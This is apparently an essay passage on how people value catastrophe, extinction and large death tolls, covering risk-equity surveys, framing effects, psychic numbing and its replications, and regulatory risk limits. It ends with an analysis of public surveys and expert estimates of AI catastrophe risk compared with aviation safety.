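Hammerton and colleagues asked whether society should sacrifice one person to save 99 others. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, they presented the results as evidence that most people care more about avoiding catastrophes than about equal risks. However, nobody knew who the one person would be. If it was equally likely to be any of the 100 people, each had a 1 in 100 chance of dying whichever option society chose, so a preference for equal risks gave participants no reason to favor either option.

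The same is true of the two threats to humanity, since everyone has a 10% chance of dying in both. Extinction would need a cause that threatens everyone at once. If each of 8.3 billion people instead had a separate 10% chance of dying, the death toll would almost certainly be within about 110,000 of 830 million, which is practically the same as the certain loss. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) argues more generally that Keeney's result has limited relevance to real catastrophes because it assumes that people's risks are independent.

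### Sharing the same fate

Giving people equal chances is only one kind of fairness. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* distinguishes the fairness of the process that leads to deaths from the fairness of the deaths themselves. If a coin toss decides whether Anna and Ben both live or both die, each has a 50% chance of dying. Each has the same chance if the toss instead decides which one of them dies, but only the first toss guarantees that they end up equal.

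Some experiments with money suggest that people care about sharing a common fate. Friedl and colleagues (2014), as described by Rheinberger and Treich, found that people would pay more to insure against a loss independent of other people's than against one they would share. Another experiment found that people took substantially more risk when everyone would end up with a fair share, but two others did not support this. Rohde and Rohde (2011) found that people preferred independent risks when they could gain money instead of losing it. So people seem to want a common fate in some settings, but this preference is probably not general enough to explain most of the survey results.

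Valuing equal outcomes has a strange implication for extinction. Rheinberger and Treich point out that outcomes are most equal when either nobody or everybody dies. A threat that will kill either everyone or no one guarantees such an outcome, while a certain loss of some lives divides humanity into survivors and victims. By the same reasoning, Parfit's war that kills everyone would be fairer than his war that kills 99% of people, because it would not spare anyone.

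Few people would count equality in favour of the 100% war, which leaves no survivors. Equality among the living can prevent resentment or stop some people from gaining at others' expense, but killing the last survivors does nothing for those who have already died. So someone who wants people to share the same fate in a small accident could consistently give equality no weight when that fate is extinction.

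### Bereavement and the need for someone to carry on

Schelling's family of four, who know that one of four aircraft is defective, should fly together because that nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement. If we count one bereavement each time a survivor loses a relative in the family, we can compare all the ways they could travel:

| Seating | What could happen | Expected bereavements |
|---|---|---|
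| Four separate planes | One person certainly dies | 3 |
| Two pairs | 50% chance that two die | 2 |
| Three together, one apart | 25% chance that three die, 25% chance that one dies | 1.5 |
| All together | 25% chance that four die | 0 |

The more likely family members are to either all survive or all die, the less they can expect to grieve for each other, although friends and other relatives would still mourn any deaths.

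Some families prefer to face a risk together. ABC7 Chicago's *Mom, son die in crash; dad, daughter on other flight* (2009) quotes a mother of three who had survived a plane crash and insisted that her family fly together on holiday because "I wouldn't want to live without them." Parents who take separate flights may be more worried about leaving their children with no parent.

The US President and Vice President travel separately for a similar reason. If every flight has a one in a million chance of crashing, flying together creates a one in a million chance of losing both. If they fly separately, the chance of losing both falls to one in a trillion, but the chance of losing at least one rises to almost two in a million. Flying separately is better if losing both is more than twice as bad as losing one, which is the opposite of the condition for preferring equal risks in Anna and Ben's case.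 The President might reasonably fly with the family but not with the Vice President, since the Vice President, unlike the family, is supposed to take over if the President dies.

Bereavement can't explain much of the survey evidence. Most people on an Underground train are strangers to one another, so 30 deaths in one accident would leave about as many grieving relatives as 30 deaths in separate accidents. Bereavement is a better reason for preferring a single disaster when it would kill whole families or villages.

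Survivors' grief is still a reason to prefer the all-or-nothing threat at the scale of extinction, because extinction would leave no one to grieve. The grief caused by the certain loss could be very large. About 7.5 billion people would survive, and a survivor with ten close friends and relatives would lose one of them on average.

Survivors' grief also affects the comparison between near-extinction and extinction. In a population of eight billion, a catastrophe that kills 80% leaves 1.6 billion survivors, who each lose an average of eight in ten of the people they were close to. If that grief is a tenth as bad as dying, it adds the equivalent of 160 million deaths to the first difference, between no catastrophe and near-extinction, and subtracts the same amount from the second, between near-extinction and extinction. The extra weight a person must give extinction, beyond the deaths themselves,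 to find it uniquely bad then rises from 4.8 billion deaths to about 5.1 billion. Some participants who thought hard about the survivors' suffering may have found the first difference greater partly for this reason.

The argument for separating the President and Vice President is a reason to avoid the risk that could kill more people at once. If one of them dies, the other can still lead the country, but if everyone dies, nobody is left to carry on. This is similar to Parfit's reason for finding the last deaths so important, and it becomes stronger as the group at risk approaches the whole of humanity.

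### Who gets the blame?

A person who chooses on society's behalf may also think about blame. Rheinberger and Treich report that, after one of Rheinberger's experiments, participants said a planner should be accountable for many small accidents but treated rare large ones as random events. A tenth fatal crash at the same junction is hard to excuse because the first nine were a warning, whereas a planner may have had no warning of a freak avalanche. Someone playing the planner would then have a reason to deal with the small accidents first.

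However, the participants gave these answers after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choices. Officials can't count on such forgiveness either. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, Frank von Hippel wrote in *The New York Times* that nuclear power was a textbook example of an industry gaining control over its regulator.

After extinction, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry or publish a newspaper. Rheinberger and Treich note that even the courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid collision. Zeckhauser makes a similar point in *Economics of Catastrophes* about nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, for which neither insurance nor legal liability would have worked. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) includes weak deterrence among the reasons societies neglect rare catastrophes.

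A planner who cared only about avoiding blame would have little reason to prevent extinction, because no one would be left to blame them. This might help explain why the risk is neglected, but it gives the people the planner is supposed to protect no reason to prefer a threat that would kill either everyone or no one. Survey participants who imagine being that planner might still prefer it because they would escape blame.

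### How the question describes the deaths

Answers also depend on whether researchers describe the options in terms of deaths or survivors. The best-known example is the Asian disease problem, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Participants read that a disease is expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One will save 200 people. The other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. With this "gain" wording, 72% chose the certain option.

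Other participants read about the same programmes in a "loss" wording. Under the certain option 400 people would die, while the gamble gave a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble. Every option has 400 expected deaths, so most people appeared catastrophe-averse with one wording and catastrophe-accepting with the other, and no single value of γ can describe both results.

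Druckman (2001), in *Evaluating framing effects*, repeated the experiment and added a third version that stated both the deaths and the survivors for each outcome. In the gain wording, 68% of people chose the certain option, compared with 23% in the loss wording. In the combined version, 43% chose it and 57% still took the gamble.

Druckman proposed the combined version as a baseline for what people prefer without a frame. The loss wording raised support for the gamble by about 20 percentage points over that baseline. Researchers who ask only about deaths may therefore find stronger catastrophe acceptance than they would with a more complete question. For example, Fischhoff (1983) emphasized the loss of life in questions about death tolls of up to 100,000, and at least 70% of participants chose the gamble every time.

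Stating both numbers also removes an ambiguity. In the original gain wording, the certain option states only that 200 people will be saved and omits the other 400, while the gamble describes outcomes for all 600. A participant could wonder whether some of the 400 might survive too. *Risky-choice framing effects result partly from mismatched option descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) attributes part of the effect to this kind of mismatch.

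Wording would also affect answers in a survey about the two threats to humanity. The certain loss sounds better described as "nine-tenths of humanity will be saved" than as "830 million people will die". A question should say both how many would be saved and how many would die, but even that would leave out whether humanity continues. In the Asian disease problem, the country survives even if everyone at risk dies, so participants had no reason to think about the future of a whole population.

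### Why some regulators are stricter about large accidents

Regulators of dangerous industries often take the opposite attitude from the public in these surveys. For a given site, they ask how likely it is each year that an accident will kill at least one person, at least ten, at least a hundred, and so on. They compare these probabilities with a limit that falls as the number of deaths rises.

TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes the Dutch limit for hazardous plants, which is that the yearly probability of an accident that kills n or more people should be at most 0.001/n². The table compares this with a neutral limit of 0.001/n.

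| Deaths | Dutch limit, per year | Neutral limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Dutch authorities use the limit as a reference point. They can accept a plant that exceeds it, but they have to justify accepting any plant, even one within the limit. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) found that European practice was converging on the same numbers.

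Researchers have found little public aversion to large numbers of deaths, so supporters of the steep limit make a weak argument when they cite it. A better argument is that large accidents can do damage beyond the deaths, for instance by overwhelming hospitals.

Schaerlaekens (2025), an official in the government of Flanders, offers another defence in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*. Schaerlaekens argues that keeping homes away from dangerous plants is often easy and has few disadvantages, so planners may as well set a strict standard. A plant that fails the standard poses a needless risk, but not necessarily an intolerable one. It can therefore be a mistake to apply the same limit to an airport, which is much harder to separate from the people around it and brings different benefits.

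Flanders is stricter than the Netherlands about large accidents. A plant fails the Flemish limit if an accident there could cause more than about 1,000 casualties, however unlikely the accident is. Critics object that this cut-off gives a company no credit for making a disaster far less likely. Schaerlaekens defends the cut-off with three rules from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in order of priority: dismiss unrealistic possibilities, avoid catastrophes, and minimize the expected loss of life. On this view, avoiding an accident that could realistically kill more than 1,000 people takes priority over minimizing expected deaths.

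Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was more sceptical of giving large accidents extra weight. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed a risk limit that gave them no extra weight. It told inspectors to rely on expected deaths because recent research had questioned formulas that count deaths more heavily when they happen together. The guidance also didn't require companies to reduce a risk solely because it could kill many people at once. HSE still wanted inspectors to consider such accidents, and its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that decisions about the cost of safety should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

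There is also a technical objection to these limits. Rheinberger and Treich cite a proof by Evans and Verlander (1997) that choosing by such a limit means judging each option only at the point where its risk is highest relative to the limit. This can give perverse results. Suppose the only possible accident at a fuel depot would kill exactly ten people and has a yearly probability of 1.1 in 100,000, which breaks the Dutch limit. A chemical works could have accidents of any size up to 1,000 deaths, but it complies because its probabilities are at 90% of the limit throughout. Yet the chemical works has 13 times as many expected deaths as the depot, and even someone with a γ of 2 would rate it about 11 times as bad.

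The Netherlands doesn't apply its aversion to large death tolls consistently either. According to the Dutch thesis *How safe is safe enough?*, cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences count every death equally, although a flood can also kill many people at once. Officials might have good reasons to treat floods and factories differently, but a general belief that large tolls deserve extra weight can't explain the difference.

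None of these limits was designed for extinction. If we extended the Dutch line to 8.3 billion deaths, the highest acceptable probability would be about 1 in 69 billion trillion per year. Nobody could show that an activity met this standard if it could conceivably cause extinction. Even this limit would not account for the loss of humanity's future. Some of the practical reasons for a steep limit, such as keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed, would not apply if everyone died.

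The Flemish cut-off is a better model for an extinction premium because it adds a special rule at a particular death toll. A similar rule could apply only when nobody survives. But under Rescher's order of priorities, the weight given to extinction would depend heavily on its estimated probability. Officials would put avoiding extinction before saving any number of other lives if they judged it just realistic enough to consider, but would give it no weight if they judged it slightly less likely and dismissed it as unrealistic.

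## Does concern grow in step with the number of deaths?

People who read about a disaster rely mostly on their feelings, which often grow much more slowly than the number of victims. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, the psychologist Paul Slovic asks why the world keeps ignoring genocides when people make extraordinary efforts to rescue one person in distress. He attributes this largely to psychic numbing, in which concern per victim weakens as the number of victims grows. If that weakening continues all the way to billions of deaths, people may hardly distinguish a catastrophe that kills most of humanity from one that kills everyone.

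### How concern can fall behind

Suppose that the concern people feel for n victims is

C(n) = n^β

If the exponent β is 1, concern is proportional to the number of victims. If β is between 0 and 1, people show *diminishing sensitivity*: their concern keeps rising, but each further victim adds less than the one before. If β is negative, concern declines as the number of victims grows.

| Victims | Proportional concern (β = 1) | Diminishing sensitivity (β = 0.5) | Decline (β = −0.1) |
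|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.25 |

The formula looks like d^γ, but its exponent, β, describes how strongly people feel about a death toll or how large it seems to them. The γ of about 0.84 came from choices about which road accidents an official should prevent. Feelings and choices can differ, since a person can feel almost nothing for the millionth victim and still decide that this life is worth as much as the first.

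People may also respond to the proportion of those at risk who live or die. Saving 10 of 20 people saves 50%, while saving 1,000 of 100,000 saves 1%, so someone who judged only by proportion would rather save the 10.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, describe an experiment in which people's impressions of the death tolls of wars grew as the number of deaths raised to a power, β, of 0.32. They write that a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about three times as large, although 9^0.32 is only about 2. When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, β rose to 0.99, so impressions grew almost in proportion to deaths. Since the exponent changed with the units, it can't be a fixed feature of how people value lives.

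### Equal numbers of lives in camps of different sizes

In 1994, more than a million refugees fled the war in Rwanda, and cholera spread through camps in neighbouring Zaire. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine they were officials of a small country comparing four programmes of similar cost. One would improve roads, and another would create jobs. The other two would each provide enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared the programmes in pairs but never saw the two water programmes together.

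Ratings averaged 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one, on a scale from −6 (strongly preferring roads or jobs) to +6 (strongly preferring water). When the researchers then asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44% of students chose the small camp, 14% the large one, and 42% had no preference. Nearly all the students had just confirmed that both programmes would save the same number of people. A lower risk of riots over scarce water or of reinfection could be a practical reason to prefer the small camp, but only one student mentioned riots and seven mentioned infection, several of them as a reason to help the large camp.

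Attention to proportions would explain this preference, since the water saves 41% of the small camp and 1.8% of the large one. Diminishing sensitivity would explain it too. If everyone in a camp of N people would otherwise die and β is 0.5, the value of saving k of them is

N^0.5 − (N − k)^0.5

This comes to about 24 for the small camp and 4.5 for the large one.

Another experiment, with 162 students, better separates these explanations. One plane could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day, which was 45% of the need in a small camp and 2% in a large one. Some camps had hardly any clean water before the plane came, while others had so much that the plane would bring the supply up to 95% of the need. The researchers excluded students who mistakenly thought the plane would save more people in the small camps. The rest rated the plane's benefit at an average of 6.46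 out of 8 in small camps and 4.54 in large ones. They chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time.

If people have diminishing sensitivity to deaths, they should value the plane's aid much more when it brings a camp close to having no deaths. At β = 0.5, raising a large camp's supply from 93% to 95% of the need is worth about four times as much as raising it from 5% to 7%, whereas someone who judges by proportions would value the two equally. The students rated the increase from 93% to 95% only slightly higher (5.73 against 5.27, averaged over both sizes of camp), and they were about equally willing to send the plane in either case (77% and 75%). They seem to have responded mainly to the percentages, which the researchers had stated in every scenario.

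*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* makes the usual objection that knowing about people we cannot help is no reason to do less for those we can.

### One named child and millions of hungry people

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl from Mali. The other gave statistics, such as that 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. People who got the letter about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who got the statistics gave $1.17.

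Some participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. After the lesson, those who read about Rokia gave only $1.36, and those who read the statistics gave $1.26, about as little as people gave without the lesson. In a later experiment, adding the statistics about millions of other people in need to Rokia's story lowered the average donation from $2.38 to $1.43, not much more than the $1.14 that people gave after reading the statistics alone.

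However, the two letters differed in much more than the number of victims. Rokia had a name, a face and a story, while the other letter was about rainfall and the maize harvest. Participants may also have doubted that a few dollars would help in a famine. Ratings of how upset, sympathetic or touched people felt did not differ significantly between the letters, although donations did. The experiment tested what makes people give, so it is only indirect evidence of how bad they think it is when more people die.

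### From one child to two

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, varied the number of victims more cleanly by giving every child a name and a photograph. They asked Swedish students to donate to one child or to two. With hypothetical money, the average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. With real money, the gap shrank to 24.5 against 21.5, which reached the usual standard of significance only because the researchers used a one-sided test. (The ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10.)

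In another experiment, 107 students saw one, two and eight children in turn and had 70 kronor from which they could donate. The researchers measured activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling, as a sign of pleasant feelings, and reported it on a standardized scale.

| Children | Average donation (kronor) | Donation per child (kronor) | Smile-muscle activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 0.41 |
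| 2 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 2.7 | 0.09 |

Total donations fell slightly, so this is a decline and not just diminishing sensitivity. Pleasant feelings dropped sharply between one child and two, then barely changed. Activity in the muscle used for frowning did not fall and was highest for eight children, though the trend was not significant. The pleasure of helping seems to have faded, but distress about the children's situation may not have. Distress is probably closer to what people would feel about extinction.

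Donations are also a poor measure of how bad a situation is. Twenty-five kronor buys the same amount of food however many children are hungry, so a person who thought eight starving children were eight times as bad as one could sensibly give the same amount in both cases. Västfjäll and colleagues asked people whether the donation would make a real difference. They were a little less confident of this with two children than with one (4.1 against 4.4 out of 5), but that difference didn't account for the fall in donations.

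### The death tolls people are used to

Christopher Olivola proposes in the British Academy Review (2010) that people have no built-in scale for deaths. In the theory he developed with Namika Sagara, people judge a death toll by its rank among the events they can remember.

Suppose someone remembers ten disasters, which killed 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 12, 15, 60, 300 and 5,000 people. A toll of 10 is higher than five of these and a toll of 20 is higher than seven, so the ten additional deaths make a noticeable difference. Tolls of 1,000 and 1,010 are both higher than nine of them, so ten additional deaths make no difference. Small accidents are far more common than large ones, so most people's memories would produce this diminishing sensitivity.

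The theory predicts that people who hear about large disasters more often will be better at telling high death tolls apart. Olivola and Sagara surveyed people in four countries and found that sensitivity to each additional death fell more sharply as tolls rose in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where such disasters are more common. These countries differ in many other ways, so a separate experiment is better evidence. The researchers controlled which death tolls participants saw beforehand, and this changed how willing participants were to take risks with people's lives.

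If Olivola and Sagara are right, someone may react weakly to a very high death toll because they have nothing to compare it with, rather than because they believe the additional deaths matter less.

### Repeating the experiments

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the refugee experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both attempts at the experiment with water-purification planes reproduced the original result. Camp size accounted for 62% of the relevant variation in answers in one attempt and 24% in the other, compared with 55% in the original. But all three attempts at the experiment with roads and jobs found the opposite of the original result: participants preferred to save 4,500 people in the larger camp.

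The way the questions present the numbers may explain the difference. Students in the plane experiment read that aid would raise the supply of clean water from 5% to 50% of a small camp's need, or from 5% to 7% of a large one's. The experiment with roads and jobs gave only the number of lives saved and the size of each camp. A camp of 250,000 may seem like the greater emergency to someone who doesn't work out the percentage. Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including whether people evaluate the options separately, how they compare them, and whether they put their own country first.

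So people probably use proportions when a question states them, but don't reliably calculate them on their own. This matters for judgments about extinction because Schubert and colleagues described their catastrophes as killing 80% or 100% of the world's population, not 6.4 or 8 billion people.

The experiment with Rokia has fared worse in replication. FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in an online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat it, by Maier, Wong and Feldman, and classes it as a failure. Whether the victim was identified explained essentially none of the variation in their results, with a confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.3%.

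In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. The most sensitive studies, including one with 12,802 participants, found almost no effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed these experiments with a method that corrects for journals' preference for positive results, and estimated a correlation of 0.002.

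*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* (Replication Index) criticizes this method for giving some weight to a model in which the effect is exactly zero, which can pull the estimate towards zero when the effect is real. This is a fair reason not to take the estimate of 0.002 literally, but it doesn't explain why the largest study found so little or why the replication failed.

Evidence that concern actually falls as the number of deaths rises is also mixed. Västfjäll and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, though the amount needed was the same. When other researchers repeated a hypothetical version of this experiment with 1,835 Americans, participants offered about as much for eight children as for one and reported about as much distress. Many participants chose $5, the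 most the donation scale allowed, so the scale could have hidden a modest difference.

In *Helping one or helping many?*, a review of the research, Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019) describe demonstrations of compassion fade as common. They may seem more common than they are if researchers who found no effect were less likely to publish. In *Compassion for all*, Meier finds that real online donations contradict compassion fade. Campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe raised more as the apparent number of people in need increased, though each additional person added less. Campaigns for larger groups may have more friends and relatives to ask for money, which would make donors seem more responsive to numbers than they are.

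These tests support diminishing sensitivity much more strongly than decline. Even the American replication that found no difference between one child and eight did not show proportional concern, under which eight children should have caused much more distress. The most reliable result comes from the plane experiment and concerns how people judge aid programmes when they see percentages. Neither the original researchers nor their critics have shown that feelings usually peak at a single victim.

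### Judging disasters alone or side by side

How closely concern tracks the number of deaths depends heavily on whether people can compare the options. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students to imagine running a charitable foundation that could give $10 million to a medical institution. The students read on separate pages about diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year, and said how many lives a treatment for each would have to save to deserve the money.

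About 65% of the students required a treatment to save more lives when the disease was deadlier. Their median requirement rose from 9,000 lives to 60,000 and then to 100,000. Another 28% required the same number for all three diseases, with a median of 100. Some students may have reasoned that a good treatment for a common disease ought to save more people, so a higher requirement doesn't prove that they valued each life less.

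The same students then saw three treatments together. One would save 10,000 of the 15,000 people, another 15,000 of the 160,000, and the last 20,000 of the 290,000. Most students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by proportion. (The paper puts the majority at over 60%, but its reported shares add up to about 110%, so at least one is wrong.) People can evidently take the number of lives saved into account when they see the figures side by side.

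However, seeing options together doesn't necessarily make people more generous. Small and colleagues describe another experiment by Kogut and Ritov, in which some participants could donate to a single child, to a group or to both, while others saw only the child or only the group. The child received more than the group when people saw only one option, but about the same when they saw both. Fewer people donated when they saw both, and the average donation was lower.

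Coleman and colleagues asked people to rank extinction against other problems, and the comparison may have weakened concern in a similar way. People might rank extinction higher if the list also stated how many deaths were at stake in each problem.

### What numbing predicts for extinction

None of these experiments involved a death toll close to human extinction. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used scenarios with death tolls of up to 290,000 a year. They suggest that people might struggle to grasp the difference between 10,000, 100,000 and a million deaths in a nuclear war, but they did not test this.

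If diminishing sensitivity did extend to such numbers, the last deaths would add relatively little concern. At β = 0.32, the exponent for war deaths, a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would cause 93% as much concern as one that killed everyone. Someone who judged badness by this concern would find extinction uniquely bad only if they added an extinction premium worth at least 86% of the badness of everyone's death.

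Olivola and Sagara's theory leads to a similar prediction. A catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would rank above every disaster a person could remember, and so would one that killed everyone. Every remembered disaster would therefore fall between no deaths and 80%, with none between 80% and 100% except the 80% catastrophe in the question itself.

Proportions might instead increase concern about extinction, because 100% is the highest proportion possible. Small and colleagues suggest that a single identified victim attracts sympathy partly because she is "1 of 1, or 100%" of the group that people have in mind. Extinction likewise kills everyone in the group, which people can understand even if they can't picture eight billion deaths.

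But a proportion depends on the group chosen. A landslide that kills all 200 people in a village kills 100% of the village, so a person who went purely by proportions would have no reason to think extinction worse. The choice of group matters in Parfit's comparison too. As shares of humanity, the first difference in the 80% version is 80 percentage points and the second is 20, so the first is larger. But the last 1.6 billion people are also 100% of the survivors, and someone who thought of them that way might find their deaths especially terrible.

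There is some evidence that people respond differently to a group when they see it as a unit. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 131 students how much they would hypothetically give to children who were unrelated or from one family. The average was 31.8 kronor for one child, 20.0 for eight unrelated children and 32.1 for eight from one family. People might feel more about extinction if they thought of humanity as a single family or species, which would fit the finding that a higher share found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. But each version of the question had only about 26 students, and eight siblings are much easier to picture than the human race.

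Another of their experiments suggests that people care about the difference between some deaths and none. The researchers asked 559 students to choose how to deal with a train leaking toxic chemicals. One plan would kill either 40 or 60 people, with equal probability. The other was equally likely to kill 150 people or nobody. About half of the students chose the second plan, although its expected toll was 75 deaths, compared with 50 for the first. When the second plan's better outcome was the death of one engineer rather than no deaths, only 34% chose it, although the change raised its expected toll by just half a death.

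The students seem to have cared far more about losing the chance that everyone lives than half a death would justify. The difference between a few survivors and none could have a similar effect. But the engineer had a name and a photograph, so the students may have been reacting to him as an individual. The experiment also did not test outcomes in which nobody is left.

Extinction would also kill the participants and everyone they love, whereas the victims in almost all of these studies were strangers. People can feel strongly about those deaths without imagining billions of others, so numbing might not weaken their concern about extinction. But this wouldn't help them distinguish extinction from near-extinction, since a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would also kill most of the people they love.

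The most direct evidence comes from Schubert and colleagues' control version, which presented catastrophes killing 80% and 100% of people side by side. Only about a fifth of the British and American participants found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that the thought of "everyone" dying doesn't have an overwhelming effect by itself. The question could easily have missed a smaller effect, and the result doesn't show that people were numb to the scale of the deaths.

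A better test would begin with a disaster that leaves humanity's future intact. Separate groups of participants could rate how bad it would be if 900, 990, 999 or all 1,000 people on a ship died. If the rating rose more at 1,000 than the earlier increases would predict, people would be giving extra weight to the loss of a whole group. Researchers could then repeat the questions with the same percentages of humanity. A much larger jump at 100% than in the ship case would suggest that people care about something that ends with the species, though researchers would still need to ask what.

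## What do surveys about AI catastrophe ask people to accept?

Researchers who study extinction and large accidents usually tell people how many would die, but those who survey the public about artificial intelligence (AI) rarely do. Some AI researchers and company leaders think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make biological weapons. Most pollsters ask whether people worry about this or how likely they think it is. Only a few ask what people would give up to avoid it, or what chance of it they would tolerate.

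*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nobody has established how much risk from AI society accepts, which leaves developers free to adopt their own speculative or uncheckable thresholds. A good survey could help fill that gap, but respondents would need to know what they were being asked to risk.

### A ten-year delay and a 1% risk

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI comes closer than most to asking what people would accept. Its 2025 edition had 933 Australian respondents. The psychologist Michael Noetel describes the results in an article for the University of Queensland, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026):

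| What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% expect this |
| Delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| Delaying it by 50 years | A majority would support it |
| Taking a 1% catastrophic risk to solve climate change and extend lifespans by 20 years | Half would refuse |
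| Whether government should put managing risks or driving innovation first | 72% chose managing risks |

Noetel's article doesn't define "catastrophic", and the answers could mean different things depending on how respondents understood the word. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, in Journal of Cyber Policy, describes an Australian study of experts in which a risk was catastrophic if it would kill more than 1,000 Australians a year or do over $20 billion in economic harm, so a catastrophe need not kill anyone. At the other extreme, a respondent could take the word to mean human extinction.

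Cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% prevents 45 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, and about 370 million if it would kill everyone. A ten-year delay seems like a large sacrifice to prevent 45 expected deaths but a small one to prevent 370 million.

Support for the delay also doesn't show that people would tolerate the remaining 0.5% risk. They preferred it to a 5% risk, but might have preferred no risk to either.

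Support for the 50-year delay is hard to interpret because people could favor it out of concern for future generations or only for their own safety. A 40-year-old who supports it would be 90 before advanced AI arrived, and so would probably give up most of its benefits but would also avoid most of the danger.

The 1% question is the most informative because it offers a large benefit in return for the risk. Suppose a respondent expects to live another 40 years, a catastrophe would kill them immediately, and they would otherwise gain the full 20 years. Refusing gives them 40 years, while accepting gives them a 99% chance of 60 years, or 59.4 years on average. If they cared only about their life expectancy, they should accept any risk below one in three.

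Half of the respondents still refused a risk of 1%. They may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, disliked the idea of living much longer, or thought it wrong to gamble with other people's lives. They may also have been concerned about humanity's future, but a refusal alone doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model to estimate how high a probability of disaster a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. The result depends on what the modellers assume people value, so it can't replace a survey.

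### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide. He writes that expert assessments of the risk from AI are at least 4,000 times higher, and asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day.

Multiplying 150 deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year. This figure appears to be the expected deaths from a possible catastrophe, spread evenly over the years to 2100. Noetel doesn't mean that AI kills that many people now. Over 74 years, the total would be about 44 million deaths, which is 2% of 2.2 billion. The lowest expert estimate Noetel cites is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If the comparison rests on that estimate, it assumes a catastrophe that would kill about 2.2 billion people on average, or more than a quarter of humanity.

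That average could describe very different risks. One is a 2% chance of a disaster that kills 2.2 billion people and leaves six billion survivors. Another is a 0.4% chance of extinction combined with a 1.6% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Both come to roughly 600,000 expected deaths a year, but in the second case extinction accounts for about 70% of them. The 4,000 figure is the same for both, so it gives no extra weight to the loss of humanity's future.

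The comparison also gives no extra weight to deaths happening together. Five crashes a day would kill about 600,000 people every year, whereas the risk from AI would be closer to a 1 in 3,700 chance each year of killing 2.2 billion. These are equally bad only if every death counts the same. If each crash is treated as a separate accident with about 330 deaths, the exponent of 0.84 from the road-accident experiment makes the rare disaster only about 8% as bad as the daily crashes. An exponent of 1.1 makes it about 4.8 times as bad. Neither exponent is reliable for disasters this large, but the calculation shows how much the comparison depends on counting every death the same.

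The gap also depends on how much people fly. Spread over 8.3 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year gives each person an annual risk of about 1 in 14,000, the same as the risk from about 2,200 flights a year, or six a day. AI would be about 1,100 times as dangerous as flying for someone who takes two flights a year, and about 22 times for someone who takes 100. The figure of 4,000 is for the world as a whole, where people take an average of about half a flight a year.

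Safety regulators avoid this problem by limiting the risk per unit of activity. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour. Airlines can therefore double their flights, and probably their yearly deaths, without becoming less safe by this standard. AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour.

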